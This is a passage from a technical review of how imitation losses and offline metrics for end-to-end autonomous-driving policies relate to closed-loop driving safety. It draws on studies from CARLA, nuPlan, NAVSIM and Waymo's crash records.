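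Losses that allow several plans help only partly. Over many logs, they let a policy learn both to overtake and to wait, but in any one scene they count only the human's choice as correct. If the human overtook a cyclist, the loss treats both waiting and hitting the cyclist only as plans the human did not follow.

The human's path may also fail a safety check. *SAGE* (2026), which predicts paths through roadworks, notes that recorded human paths sometimes come close to objects. It therefore calculates its safety scores only on the 2,086 episodes in which the human's path passes the checks.

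### Distant waypoints dominate the sum

If the planned speed is wrong by a constant amount, the position error grows steadily. In a four-second plan with a waypoint every half second, the error is eight times as large at the last waypoint as at the first. The second half of the plan then accounts for 72% of the total position error, or 85% if the loss squares the errors. In *ResAD*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes training concentrate on the least predictable part of the plan rather than on the next second or two, which matter most for avoiding an immediate collision.

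The strength of this effect depends on the error function. If the network outputs positions directly, squared error gives a larger gradient for waypoints further from the log. Plain distance gives a gradient of the same size for every waypoint, so the imbalance is smaller than the totals suggest.

A designer can correct the imbalance by dividing each waypoint's error by the typical error at that time. Zheng and colleagues take a related approach. Their network predicts how the human's path departs from continuing at the current velocity, and they rescale that departure before calculating the loss. Rescaling raised their planner's NAVSIM score from 86.3 to 87.2, and the scores of two versions of an older planner, Transfuser, by 0.4 and 0.3 points. However, their published formula uses the same range for all time steps in each direction. This changes the balance between forward and sideways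 errors but not between near and distant waypoints, so the gain may not come from time weighting.

Giving distant waypoints less weight also has a drawback, because many mistakes, such as ending up in the wrong lane or continuing towards an obstacle, only become visible late in a plan. Sun and colleagues found that displacement error over five seconds reflected added threats better than error over three seconds.

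### Plans that a car cannot follow

ADE treats each waypoint separately, so a jerky plan can score as well as a smooth one. Plans in Alpamayo-R1, for example, have a waypoint every tenth of a second. At that spacing, a plan whose waypoints are all 10 cm ahead of the human's has an average error of 10 cm and is smooth after its first step. A plan whose waypoints alternate between 10 cm ahead and 10 cm behind has the same average error, but following it would take accelerations of 40 m/s², about four times that of gravity.

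Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested how much this matters when a policy controls the car. They first ran VaVAM, a policy that generates plans by flow matching, in the HUGSIM simulator on scenes from nuScenes. Plans from episodes that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 m from the human path, compared with 2.0 m for plans from completed episodes. Closeness to the human path was therefore a poor sign of safety here, but the episodes covered different situations, so the result does not show that staying close causes crashes.

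The faults were most common in the middle of the plans. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the car would overlap another road user at each planned waypoint. It did at 1.2% of first waypoints, 8.2% of those 2.5 s ahead, and 3.5% of final ones. Most violations of limits on acceleration, jerk and turning also occurred in the middle.

They then built a smoothing step, called Endpoint-Constrained Optimization (ECO), which runs after the policy and before the controller. It keeps the final waypoint fixed, along with the car's current position and its last two. It moves the waypoints in between to minimise

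$$3\,S+8\,C+0.05\,D ,$$

where $S$ measures abrupt changes between successive steps, $C$ penalises sharp turns, and $D$ is the squared distance from the original plan. ECO needs no training, and it uses neither a map nor the positions of other road users. On 34 nuScenes scenes in HUGSIM, it had these effects on VaVAM and UniAD:

| | Change in average error | Waypoints over a motion limit | Closed-loop score |
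|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 3 cm lower | 44% before, 0% after | 23.1 before, 39.6 after |
| UniAD | 3 cm higher | 16% before, 0% after | 27.8 before, 37.3 after |

The scores rose by 16.5 and 9.5 points, although the plans' distance from the human path changed by only centimetres. A displacement loss would have barely fallen for the first improvement and would have risen for the second, because UniAD's plans moved slightly away from the human path.

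Some of the gain in HUGSIM's score comes from comfort. On the full test set of 185 scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, but its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 52 to 54. ECO also improved AlpaSim's score, which does not include comfort. At-fault collisions fell from 18.0% to 15.2% of scenes for VaVAM and from 9.3% to 5.5% for DiffusionDrive, though VaVAM left the road slightly more often. The gains in HUGSIM were large on easy scenes and small on hard ones, which makes sense because ECO cannot add a stop that the policy did not plan.

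A loss on waypoints also leaves out the effect of the controller, which turns the plan into steering and pedal commands. Without ECO, VaVAM scored 11.0 in AlpaSim with one controller and 32.8 with another, a bigger difference than ECO made with either.

A training loss can discourage undrivable plans by comparing speeds and accelerations as well as positions. DIVA goes further by using a model of the car that produces only motion the car could carry out. When Wang and colleagues removed this model and trained on the recorded commands directly, average steering error on logged data fell from 0.0145 to 0.0094, but the driving score dropped from 69.3 to 62.0. That version also lost two training aids that depend on the model, which may explain part of the drop.

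### Rare events disappear in the average

Xu, Lin and colleagues estimate that the challenging situations in Waymo's dataset make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Suppose 0.03% of logged frames are critical, and a new policy is 5 m worse than the old one on every one of them. Its average error rises by

$$0.0003\times 5\text{ m}=0.0015\text{ m},$$

or 1.5 mm. An improvement of 2 mm in ordinary cruising would more than make up for it.

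When comparing policies, a team can also report the average over the worst frames, as *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) does for the worst 10%, 5% and 1%. If the critical frames were already among the worst 1%, the average for that group would rise by 15 cm, compared with 1.5 mm for the average over all frames. But this average still measures distance, so it can miss a small error that causes a crash.

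Training can give rare frames more weight. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, calculate the weights from what the human did next. Braking harder than 3 m/s², slowing by more than 30% and pulling away from rest all raise a frame's weight, with larger weights for rarer events and a maximum of 15. They then rescale the weights to average 1:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\ell_i .$$

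Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on frame $i$, $w_i$ is that frame's weight and $\bar w$ is the average weight. Without the rescaling, larger weights would increase the whole loss and act like a higher learning rate.

Combining the weighting with training the model to recognise traffic lights and stop lines reduced how often the plan overshot the stop line, from 7.3% to 6.8% of red-light cases. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%, but the recognition training alone raised them to 4.0%, so the weighting was probably not the main cause.

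Reweighting has limited benefit when events are very rare. If only the critical 0.03% of frames had the maximum weight of 15, the 1.5 mm in the example would become 2.2 cm. For those frames to make up half of the total weight, each would need a weight of about 3,300, and a few mislabelled frames could then distort the whole policy.

Weights based on the driver's action also change which action is best for the policy. With absolute error and equal weights, the best policy brakes when more than half of comparable drivers braked. If braking frames have 15 times the weight of other frames, it brakes when more than one in 16 did. This resembles the quantile loss in the previous section. Weights based only on the situation would not change the best action for a perfect policy, but they would make a real network use more of its capacity on the situations with higher weights.

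Other methods choose the frames differently:

- *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights frames by how rare the expert's action is. In the CARLA town used for training, the weighted policy matched the expert's perfect driving score, while the unweighted one averaged about 81.
- *DRIFT* gives more weight to short paths, so that slow driving in congestion is not swamped by the larger errors of fast driving.
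- *CARE-Drive* (2026) doubles the weight of a scene when the policy's plan has a lower NAVSIM score than the human's path. It updates the weights before each pass through the data after the first. The score only selects the scenes, and the loss on them is still distance from the human path.

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which data to emphasise, using more than 100,000 real scenarios for training. In simulation, the collision rate fell from 16.0% with uniform sampling to 5.5% when training favoured data on which five simpler cloned policies disagreed. Emphasising single moments worked better for quick reactions, and emphasising whole scenarios for long-range planning. The tested policies learned from a reward as well as from the human's actions, so a policy trained only with a displacement loss might benefit less.

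### Why developers keep using distance

Measuring distance from the human path requires only the recorded path, with no labels, map or hand-written rules. For this reason, *DriveMLP* uses distance from the expert as a reward. Its only other constraints end a drive when it strays too far from the log for the comparison to make sense.

Rules also have gaps. Xu, Lin and colleagues point out that collision-based scores need the positions and future paths of other road users, which are hard to provide for something like a flock of birds. A rule against leaving the road would penalise a driver who sensibly puts two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash. In both cases, the human's path is still a usable target. *SAGE* interprets its rule-based measures together with displacement error because a path that is too short can score well on the rules.

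Displacement error also gives some information about safety. Sun and colleagues found that, among a single planner's plans, those with larger errors tended to have more added threats. Displacement error is therefore more useful for finding a policy's bad plans than for choosing between policies.

Imitation can also capture habits that nobody has written down, but the loss may penalize a policy very little for missing them. If a driver gives a wobbling cyclist an extra half metre for half of a four-second plan, a policy that does not move over has an average error of 0.25 m, about the same as if it had driven 0.4 km/h too slowly.

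## Checking whether a lower loss means better driving

Calculating what a loss charges for shows which mistakes it treats as cheap, but not how often trained policies make them. To find out, a team has to let policies drive and compare the results with their errors on logged data:

1. Train a few dozen policies that differ in the same ways as the options under consideration. To choose between two losses, for example, train some policies with each.
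2. Calculate one common error for all of them on the same held-out logs. The training losses themselves may not be comparable, since a cross-entropy of 0.6 and an absolute error of 0.6 m measure different things.
3. Run every policy in closed loop on the same scenarios, and repeat the runs if the results vary.
4. Correlate the errors with the driving results.
5. Find the exceptions, where a policy with a lower error drove worse, and watch their rollouts.

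Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, provide data for a small example. They collected published results for seven policies on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. In this table, rank 1 is the lowest error or the highest driving score:

| Policy | Offline error | Rank | Driving score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 1 | 37.7 | 6 |
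| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 2 | 52.8 | 2 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 3 | 39.4 | 5 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 4 | 65.9 | 1 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 5 | 39.9 | 4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 6 | 42.9 | 3 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 7 | 23.6 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of policies. It equals 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences here add up to 48, so $\rho=1-288/336=0.14$. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report a somewhat stronger link, equivalent to 0.36, but with seven policies neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

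### What changes the correlation

A single policy can largely determine the correlation. TCP is the worst of the seven on both measures, and without it the correlation drops to −0.37, so among the other six, policies with larger errors tended to drive better. If a set of policies ranges from very bad to good, almost any metric will correlate with driving quality. Teams usually choose between policies that are all fairly good, so they should measure the correlation among those.

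A correlation measured on only a few policies is also imprecise. If eight policies give a linear correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. With 80 independently trained policies and the same correlation, it runs from about 0.3 to 0.65. Random variation in the driving test adds to the uncertainty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues put the difference between repeated CARLA runs of the same policy at about five points of driving score.

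The result also depends on the outcome measure and its scoring rules, which can change. In CARLA, a policy that completes 95% of a route without an infraction gets a driving score of 95, but the success rate counts the route as a failure. Hydra-NeXt's driving score is 65.9 under rules that penalise slow driving and 73.9 under rules that report slow driving separately and allow more time.

### Steering errors in CARLA

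Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) ran the first large test of this kind in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 policies that differed in training data, network depth, regularisation and loss, and tested each at 11 points during training. The policies controlled only the steering, while a rule-based expert controlled the throttle and brake. In each driving test, a policy attempted 25 trips.

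Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between squared steering error and success rate in a town and weather absent from the training data. They had first discarded the half of the results with the largest errors, which narrowed the range of quality.

They then kept the policies and the metric the same and changed only the held-out data. Adding noise to the expert's steering, so that the recordings included recoveries from small mistakes, raised the correlation to 0.54. Including images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. Both kinds of data show the road as seen from a car that is slightly off course, which ordinary recordings of good driving rarely do. A team that can collect such data can therefore make its offline error more informative with little extra work.

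Changing the metric also helped. On the ordinary recordings, absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. A metric that compared only the steering direction (left, straight or right) reached 0.65, and one that counted how often the error exceeded a fixed fraction of the expert's steering reached 0.64. Weighting errors by speed did not help, although a steering error at high speed takes the car off course faster.

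Two policies had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which was enough to cause a crash but hardly affected its average.

Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use error to choose between designs. For each of six design choices, such as the loss or the amount of training data, they checked in two towns whether the option with the lowest error also drove best. With squared error, it did in 6 of the 12 cases, barely better than the nearly five expected from choosing at random. With the metric based on a fraction of the expert's steering, it did in 10.

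The three outcome measures were not perfectly correlated with each other either. The average share of each trip completed and the distance between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44, so no offline error could have correlated perfectly with both.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found an even worse result on nuPlan. Their open-loop score measures how close an eight-second plan is to the human's path. Their closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort over 15 seconds of driving. Both run from 0 to 100, and these results are for traffic that reacts to the car:

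| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 92 |

Without PDM-Hybrid, the rank correlation is −0.77. IDM is a rule-based model, over twenty years old, that follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It drove better than every learned planner but had the lowest open-loop score.

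PDM-Hybrid helps explain this. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a neural network to adjust only the later waypoints. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the adjustment doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. Much of the open-loop score therefore depends on waypoints that don't affect the driving. Including PDM-Hybrid also weakens the correlation to −0.36, another sign that the correlation depends heavily on which planners are compared.

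### Testing 82 policies on longer routes

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the CARLA comparison in 2025 under harder conditions. Their 36 routes averaged 1.5 km, and the policies controlled throttle and brake as well as steering. They got 82 policies by varying the sensors and image-processing network of a single design, TransFuser, and saving versions at several points in training. They also made extra versions by randomly switching off 10% to 30% of the network during testing. These extra versions widen the range of quality, but they are not independent policies.

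The two metrics that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues did poorly, with correlations with driving score of 0.22 for the metric that sorts steering into left, straight or right and 0.56 for the one based on a fraction of the expert's steering. A metric chosen in one test may not work in another, so a team should rerun the comparison when its routes or outcome measures change.

Aich and colleagues got a correlation of 0.69 with a metric that gives more weight to frames where the policy is uncertain. They pass each frame through the network several times, with different random parts switched off, and measure how much the outputs vary. Each weighted error has the form

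$$\frac1N\sum_i u_i^{\gamma}\,\ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary error on frame $i$, $u_i$ is the variance of the outputs, and $\gamma$ controls how much the variance matters. The final metric adds several such errors together, with tuned weights. A team that copies the method should tune those weights on one set of policies and test the metric on another, because otherwise the correlation will look better than it is.

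Measuring uncertainty with several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80. Applying the uncertainty from one fixed network to all the policies still gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two different choices of network. The metric therefore probably works more by picking out frames that are difficult in general than by detecting frames that are hard for a particular policy.

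A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving score unexplained ($1-0.69^2=0.52$). The weighted error's advantage was less consistent outside the simulator. When Aich and colleagues drove a radio-controlled car through a pedestrian plaza, the plain error in steering and throttle correlated better with driving score than the weighted version did.

### Waymo's scaling result

Baniodeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the loss in Waymo's 2025 scaling study. They trained models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As they increased training compute, enlarging the model and dataset together, the cross-entropy loss on held-out data fell smoothly.

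Baniodeh and colleagues then gave each model in the series short extra training to follow a route and tested its driving in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others were learned models that could react. Every tenth of a second, the policy sampled 128 plans and chose one close to the others, with a bonus for plans that made more progress. They adjusted the bonus to make all the policies about equally assertive, because otherwise a cautious model might have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its size.

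The number of failed simulations fell roughly as

$$\eta(C)=a\,C^{b}+K_\eta ,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used for training, $b$ is negative, and $K_\eta$ is a number of failures that more computing power would not remove. The loss followed a curve of the same form, so a lower loss went with fewer failures. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they did not test a wide enough range of computing power to establish a power law for driving.

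The definition of failure makes the agreement less surprising. A simulation failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three conditions measure imitation, as the loss does. A policy that sensibly waited behind a cyclist whom the human overtook could count as a failure. The published total combines collisions with differences in progress, so it cannot show how much safer the larger models were.

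### When the loss is a useful guide

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because previous studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, whereas their own study changed only the scale. On this view, the loss is a good guide to driving quality as one model family grows, but not when comparing different designs.

The evidence mostly supports this. Dauner and colleagues and Wang, Jiang and colleagues each compared very different designs, and offline error was a poor guide to driving quality in both comparisons. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one behaviour-cloning design on increasing amounts of data. Its imitation scores and its driving both improved, with most of the gain coming from the first 20,000 scenes.

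Even among policies from the same family, a lower loss does not guarantee better driving. In one comparison by Codevilla and colleagues, the policies had the same network and data but different amounts of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. In the training town, more dropout reduced the squared error from 0.0014 to 0.0010 and then 0.0007, while the success rate fell from 92% to 84% and then 76%. With 25 trips per test, the total fall is only four trips and could be chance, but a developer who chose the policy with the lowest error would still have picked the one with the lowest success rate.

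Changing the inputs can have a similar effect. When Dauner and colleagues gave a simple version of PDM-Open two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. Aich and colleagues also started from a single design, yet no earlier offline metric had a correlation above about 0.61 in their test.

The loss therefore seems most useful when the training method stays fixed and only the scale of training changes. It can help a team decide whether more data is worth paying for. It is much less useful for choosing between training objectives, because a new objective can reduce the error while making the driving worse.

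The averages can improve together and still hide a dangerous weakness. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to decode from a policy's internal activity its forecasts of where nearby vehicles would go. More data made the policies better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they often detected the relevant vehicle too late.

### Offline scores that are closer to driving

A rule-based score such as NAVSIM's is a better offline filter than distance from the human path. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that its score correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and Bench2Drive driving scores across eight policies. But the correlation calculated from their figures is only 0.60 for the five policies with the highest NAVSIM scores,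 so the score separates weak policies from strong ones better than it ranks the strong ones.

The score for avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with driving score, compared with 0.83 for the progress score. All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, and with so little variation, the lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

The largest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data makes this doubtful, since the rules used for this comparison report slow driving separately from the driving score. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 also made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM, yet both drove better in closed loop. Finding the cause would require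 examining the rollouts.

NAVSIM tests a single plan from the human driver's position, so it cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) added a second stage to test this, and the result became NAVSIM v2. In the first stage, the policy plans four seconds ahead from a real recorded situation, and a simulator calculates where the car would end up. In the second, the policy plans again from several positions around where the human ended up. These positions are up to 2 m to either side, and further forward or back. Their camera images are generated in advance from a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

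Each new position gets a weight that depends on its distance from where the policy's own first plan ended:

$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the new position, $\hat x$ is the end of the first plan, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores. If a policy drifts left, its second-stage average therefore depends mostly on how well it drives from positions on the left.

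Cao and colleagues compared the scores of 83 planners with their closed-loop results on nuPlan. The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with those results, against 0.83 for the single-stage score and almost none for average displacement error. Two-stage scoring needs about 13 plans per scenario, which can be calculated in parallel, while an eight-second closed-loop simulation needs 80. But the planners received perfect information about the road and other vehicles, so the 0.89 correlation might not hold for policies that rely on cameras. Some of the planners only held their current motion, and including them may have raised the correlation by widening the range of planner quality.

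A separate test checked whether artificial images were causing the lower scores in the second stage. LTF, a camera-based planner, scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions. On artificial images from positions off the human's path, it scored 44.2. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in position, which is what the second stage should measure.

### Closed-loop tests and independent checks

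Pseudo-simulation allows only one correction, whereas a full closed-loop simulator simulates the consequences of every decision. The AlpaSim challenge, which KE:SAI organises with NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, uses such a simulator to test camera-based policies on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Each policy must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory, and the target is a new plan every tenth of a second. NAVSIM has no such limits, so a policy can score well there even if it is too slow or too large for a car.

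Simulator results are still only as good as the simulator's traffic, images and scoring rules. On nuPlan, replaying the human driver's path scored 94 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but only 80 when they reacted. PDM-Closed scored 92 in the reactive test, but that is little evidence that it drives better than a person. For this reason, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

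PDM-Closed also had an advantage on nuPlan because it chooses among its plans with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. In March 2026 it still had the highest overall score on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard, but its results there showed a weakness that nuPlan had missed. On a test of whether successive plans are consistent enough for a comfortable ride, it scored only 36 out of 100 in the first stage and 30 in the second.

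A team should not accept a policy based on the score it was trained on. Training can raise that score by exploiting gaps in the rules, so a high score may mean only that the optimiser worked. The team should keep at least one test entirely out of training.

Repeatedly choosing between policies on the same test has a similar effect. If a team tests 20 equally good policies and random variation in their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will on average be about 9 points too high. The winning policy needs a new test before anyone relies on its score. The AlpaSim challenge limits this problem by keeping its test scenes private and giving every team the same fixed number of submissions.

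Waymo's separate evaluation model, the Critic, checks for unsafe or illegal driving, rough braking and poor progress. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". An outside check is still necessary because the Critic's findings also shape the training data, so a kind of bad driving that the Critic misses may go uncorrected as well as unreported.

Waymo's onboard validation layer, which blocks plans that violate physical limits or traffic laws, or that risk a collision, could also help evaluate a policy. If the layer blocks more of a new version's plans on the same routes, the policy may be getting worse even if the number of crashes stays the same.

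### What road miles can prove

Crash records come closest to measuring what the operator wants, but serious crashes are so rare that the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no crashes in $n$ miles, the true rate is therefore below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

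On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death. A new fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash ($3/0.21$) to show that its rate is lower. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would take nearly two years to cover that distance. Crashes causing any injury are much more common, at 3.77 per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate of those crashes.

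Three of Waymo's cities had no crash involving a serious injury or death by the end of June 2026:

| City | Million miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The rates are per million miles. The upper limit is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but only just below it in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, so having none could easily be luck.

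The combined record is much stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to three crashes instead of about 58. Because there were three crashes rather than none, the 3 in $3/n$ becomes about 7.8, which puts the true rate below about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

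These comparisons depend on a fair human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier analysis covering 56.7 million miles, based its benchmark on police crash records and estimates of distance driven, matched to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types. Both analyses adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The newer one assumes that 32% of human drivers' crashes causing any injury are not reported to the police. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags for underreporting, which probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

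An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo had far fewer crashes than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

The breakdown by type of crash is more useful to developers than the total. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, so many of the rear-end crashes may have been other drivers hitting a Waymo car. But a car that brakes unexpectedly can also cause a rear-end crash, so developers have to look at individual cases to tell whether the Waymo car's braking was the cause.

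A crash record also builds up over many software versions, and a newly trained policy has not driven any of those miles. Even at the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a new version would have a 69% chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without an injury crash. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that a new training objective has made the car safer.

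## Shortcuts that lower the loss without better driving

When Dauner and colleagues gave a simple planner two seconds of the car's past motion, its plans matched human driving more closely but it drove worse. The motion data was accurate, and a good driver would want to know it. It made the driving worse because a network can often use such data to predict what a human did without learning why. A shortcut is an input cue that lowers the training loss in this way.

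### Why copying past motion scores well

Drivers hold a steady speed most of the time, so a car's speed now is an excellent guide to its speed a moment later. Take an invented 50-second log with ten frames per second. The car travels at 10 m/s for 40 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds until it stops, and waits at a red light for the last 7.5 seconds. Its speed is constant in 475 of the 500 frames, or 95%. Three policies predict the driver's acceleration in every frame:

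| Policy | Average absolute error | Average squared error | At the red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its current speed | 0.20 | 0.80 | Drives through |
| Repeats the previous frame's acceleration | 0.016 | 0.064 | Drives through |
| Reacts to the light, but is always off by 0.25 m/s² | 0.25 | 0.063 | Stops |

The only policy that stops has the highest absolute error. The policy that keeps its speed is wrong only in the 25 braking frames, and the one that repeats the last acceleration is wrong only in two, when braking starts and when it ends. Squared error penalizes the policy that keeps its speed more heavily, because its few errors are large, but it still cannot distinguish the policy that repeats the last acceleration from the one that stops.

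A real network can combine several cues, but using information from the road would lower its loss only slightly. Once it has learned to repeat the previous acceleration, recognising the red light would correct one more frame in 500 and lower the average absolute error by 0.008 m/s². At twenty frames per second, it would correct one more frame in 1,000. This is one reason to give extra weight to frames in which the driver's action changes, as some of the methods in the section on displacement error do.

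### Cars that brake late, keep braking or never set off

In closed loop, the past motion that the policy copies is its own. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In the logs, a driver who is braking nearly always goes on braking. A policy that has learned this pattern and brakes once by mistake keeps braking, because it bases each action on the one before.

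The same habit makes a policy brake late. KE:SAI describes policies that hold their speed when the car ahead slows down and react too late. In the braking scene from earlier sections, a policy that brakes as hard as the human has only a quarter of a second to spare.

A policy can also get stuck after stopping, which researchers call the inertia problem. If a driver waits at a light for 30 seconds, recorded at 10 frames per second, 299 of the 300 stationary frames are followed by another stationary frame. A policy that looks only at its own speed can predict that the car will stay stopped and be right on 99.7% of those frames, but on the road it would never start moving again.

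In 2019, de Haan and colleagues attributed these failures to a single problem they called causal confusion, in which the cloned policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. They write that the symptom is that "access to more information leads to worse generalization performance" when the situations change. Spencer and colleagues disagree and attribute the failures to covariate shift. The next section covers their argument.

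*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) measured the inertia problem with NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark. Each policy attempts 25 trips on empty roads, 25 in regular traffic and 25 in dense traffic. A trip fails if the car has a collision above a set force or runs out of time. The paper attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

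One study trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recorded driving by a program with perfect information. With more data, a larger share of trips failed from inertia, where the car stops and does not start again. Most of the best results came from only 10 hours of data. All the driving took place in one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra hours added a lot of cruising and waiting but few new situations. A larger and more varied dataset might not have this effect.

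A single image does not show how fast the car is moving, so Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input. They also made the network predict the car's speed from the image, so that it had to notice things like free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

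Chance also affects which fault a policy develops. Two of their policies differed only in the random seed used in training, but one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop when there was no hazard. A team that trains only one policy with each candidate loss could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the loss.

### Planners that never see the road

If copying is so effective, a planner without cameras should do well on logged data. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built such a planner, AD-MLP, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. Its only input is 21 numbers that encode the car's recent path, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average displacement error on nuScenes was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, which used cameras as well as motion data.

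AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m with only the past path as input. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m, and the command to 0.29 m. The command reveals part of the recorded path, because it is set to "left" whenever the recorded car moves more than 2 m to the left in the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" and present it as a criticism of the test.

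A follow-up study, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, sees only the command and the ego status, meaning the car's own velocity, acceleration and heading. They also tested a rule that drives straight on at the current speed, and added a measure of how often plans hit a kerb:

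| Planner | Average error | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD, without ego status | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| UniAD, with ego status | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD, without ego status | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| VAD, with ego status | 0.37 m | 2.5% |

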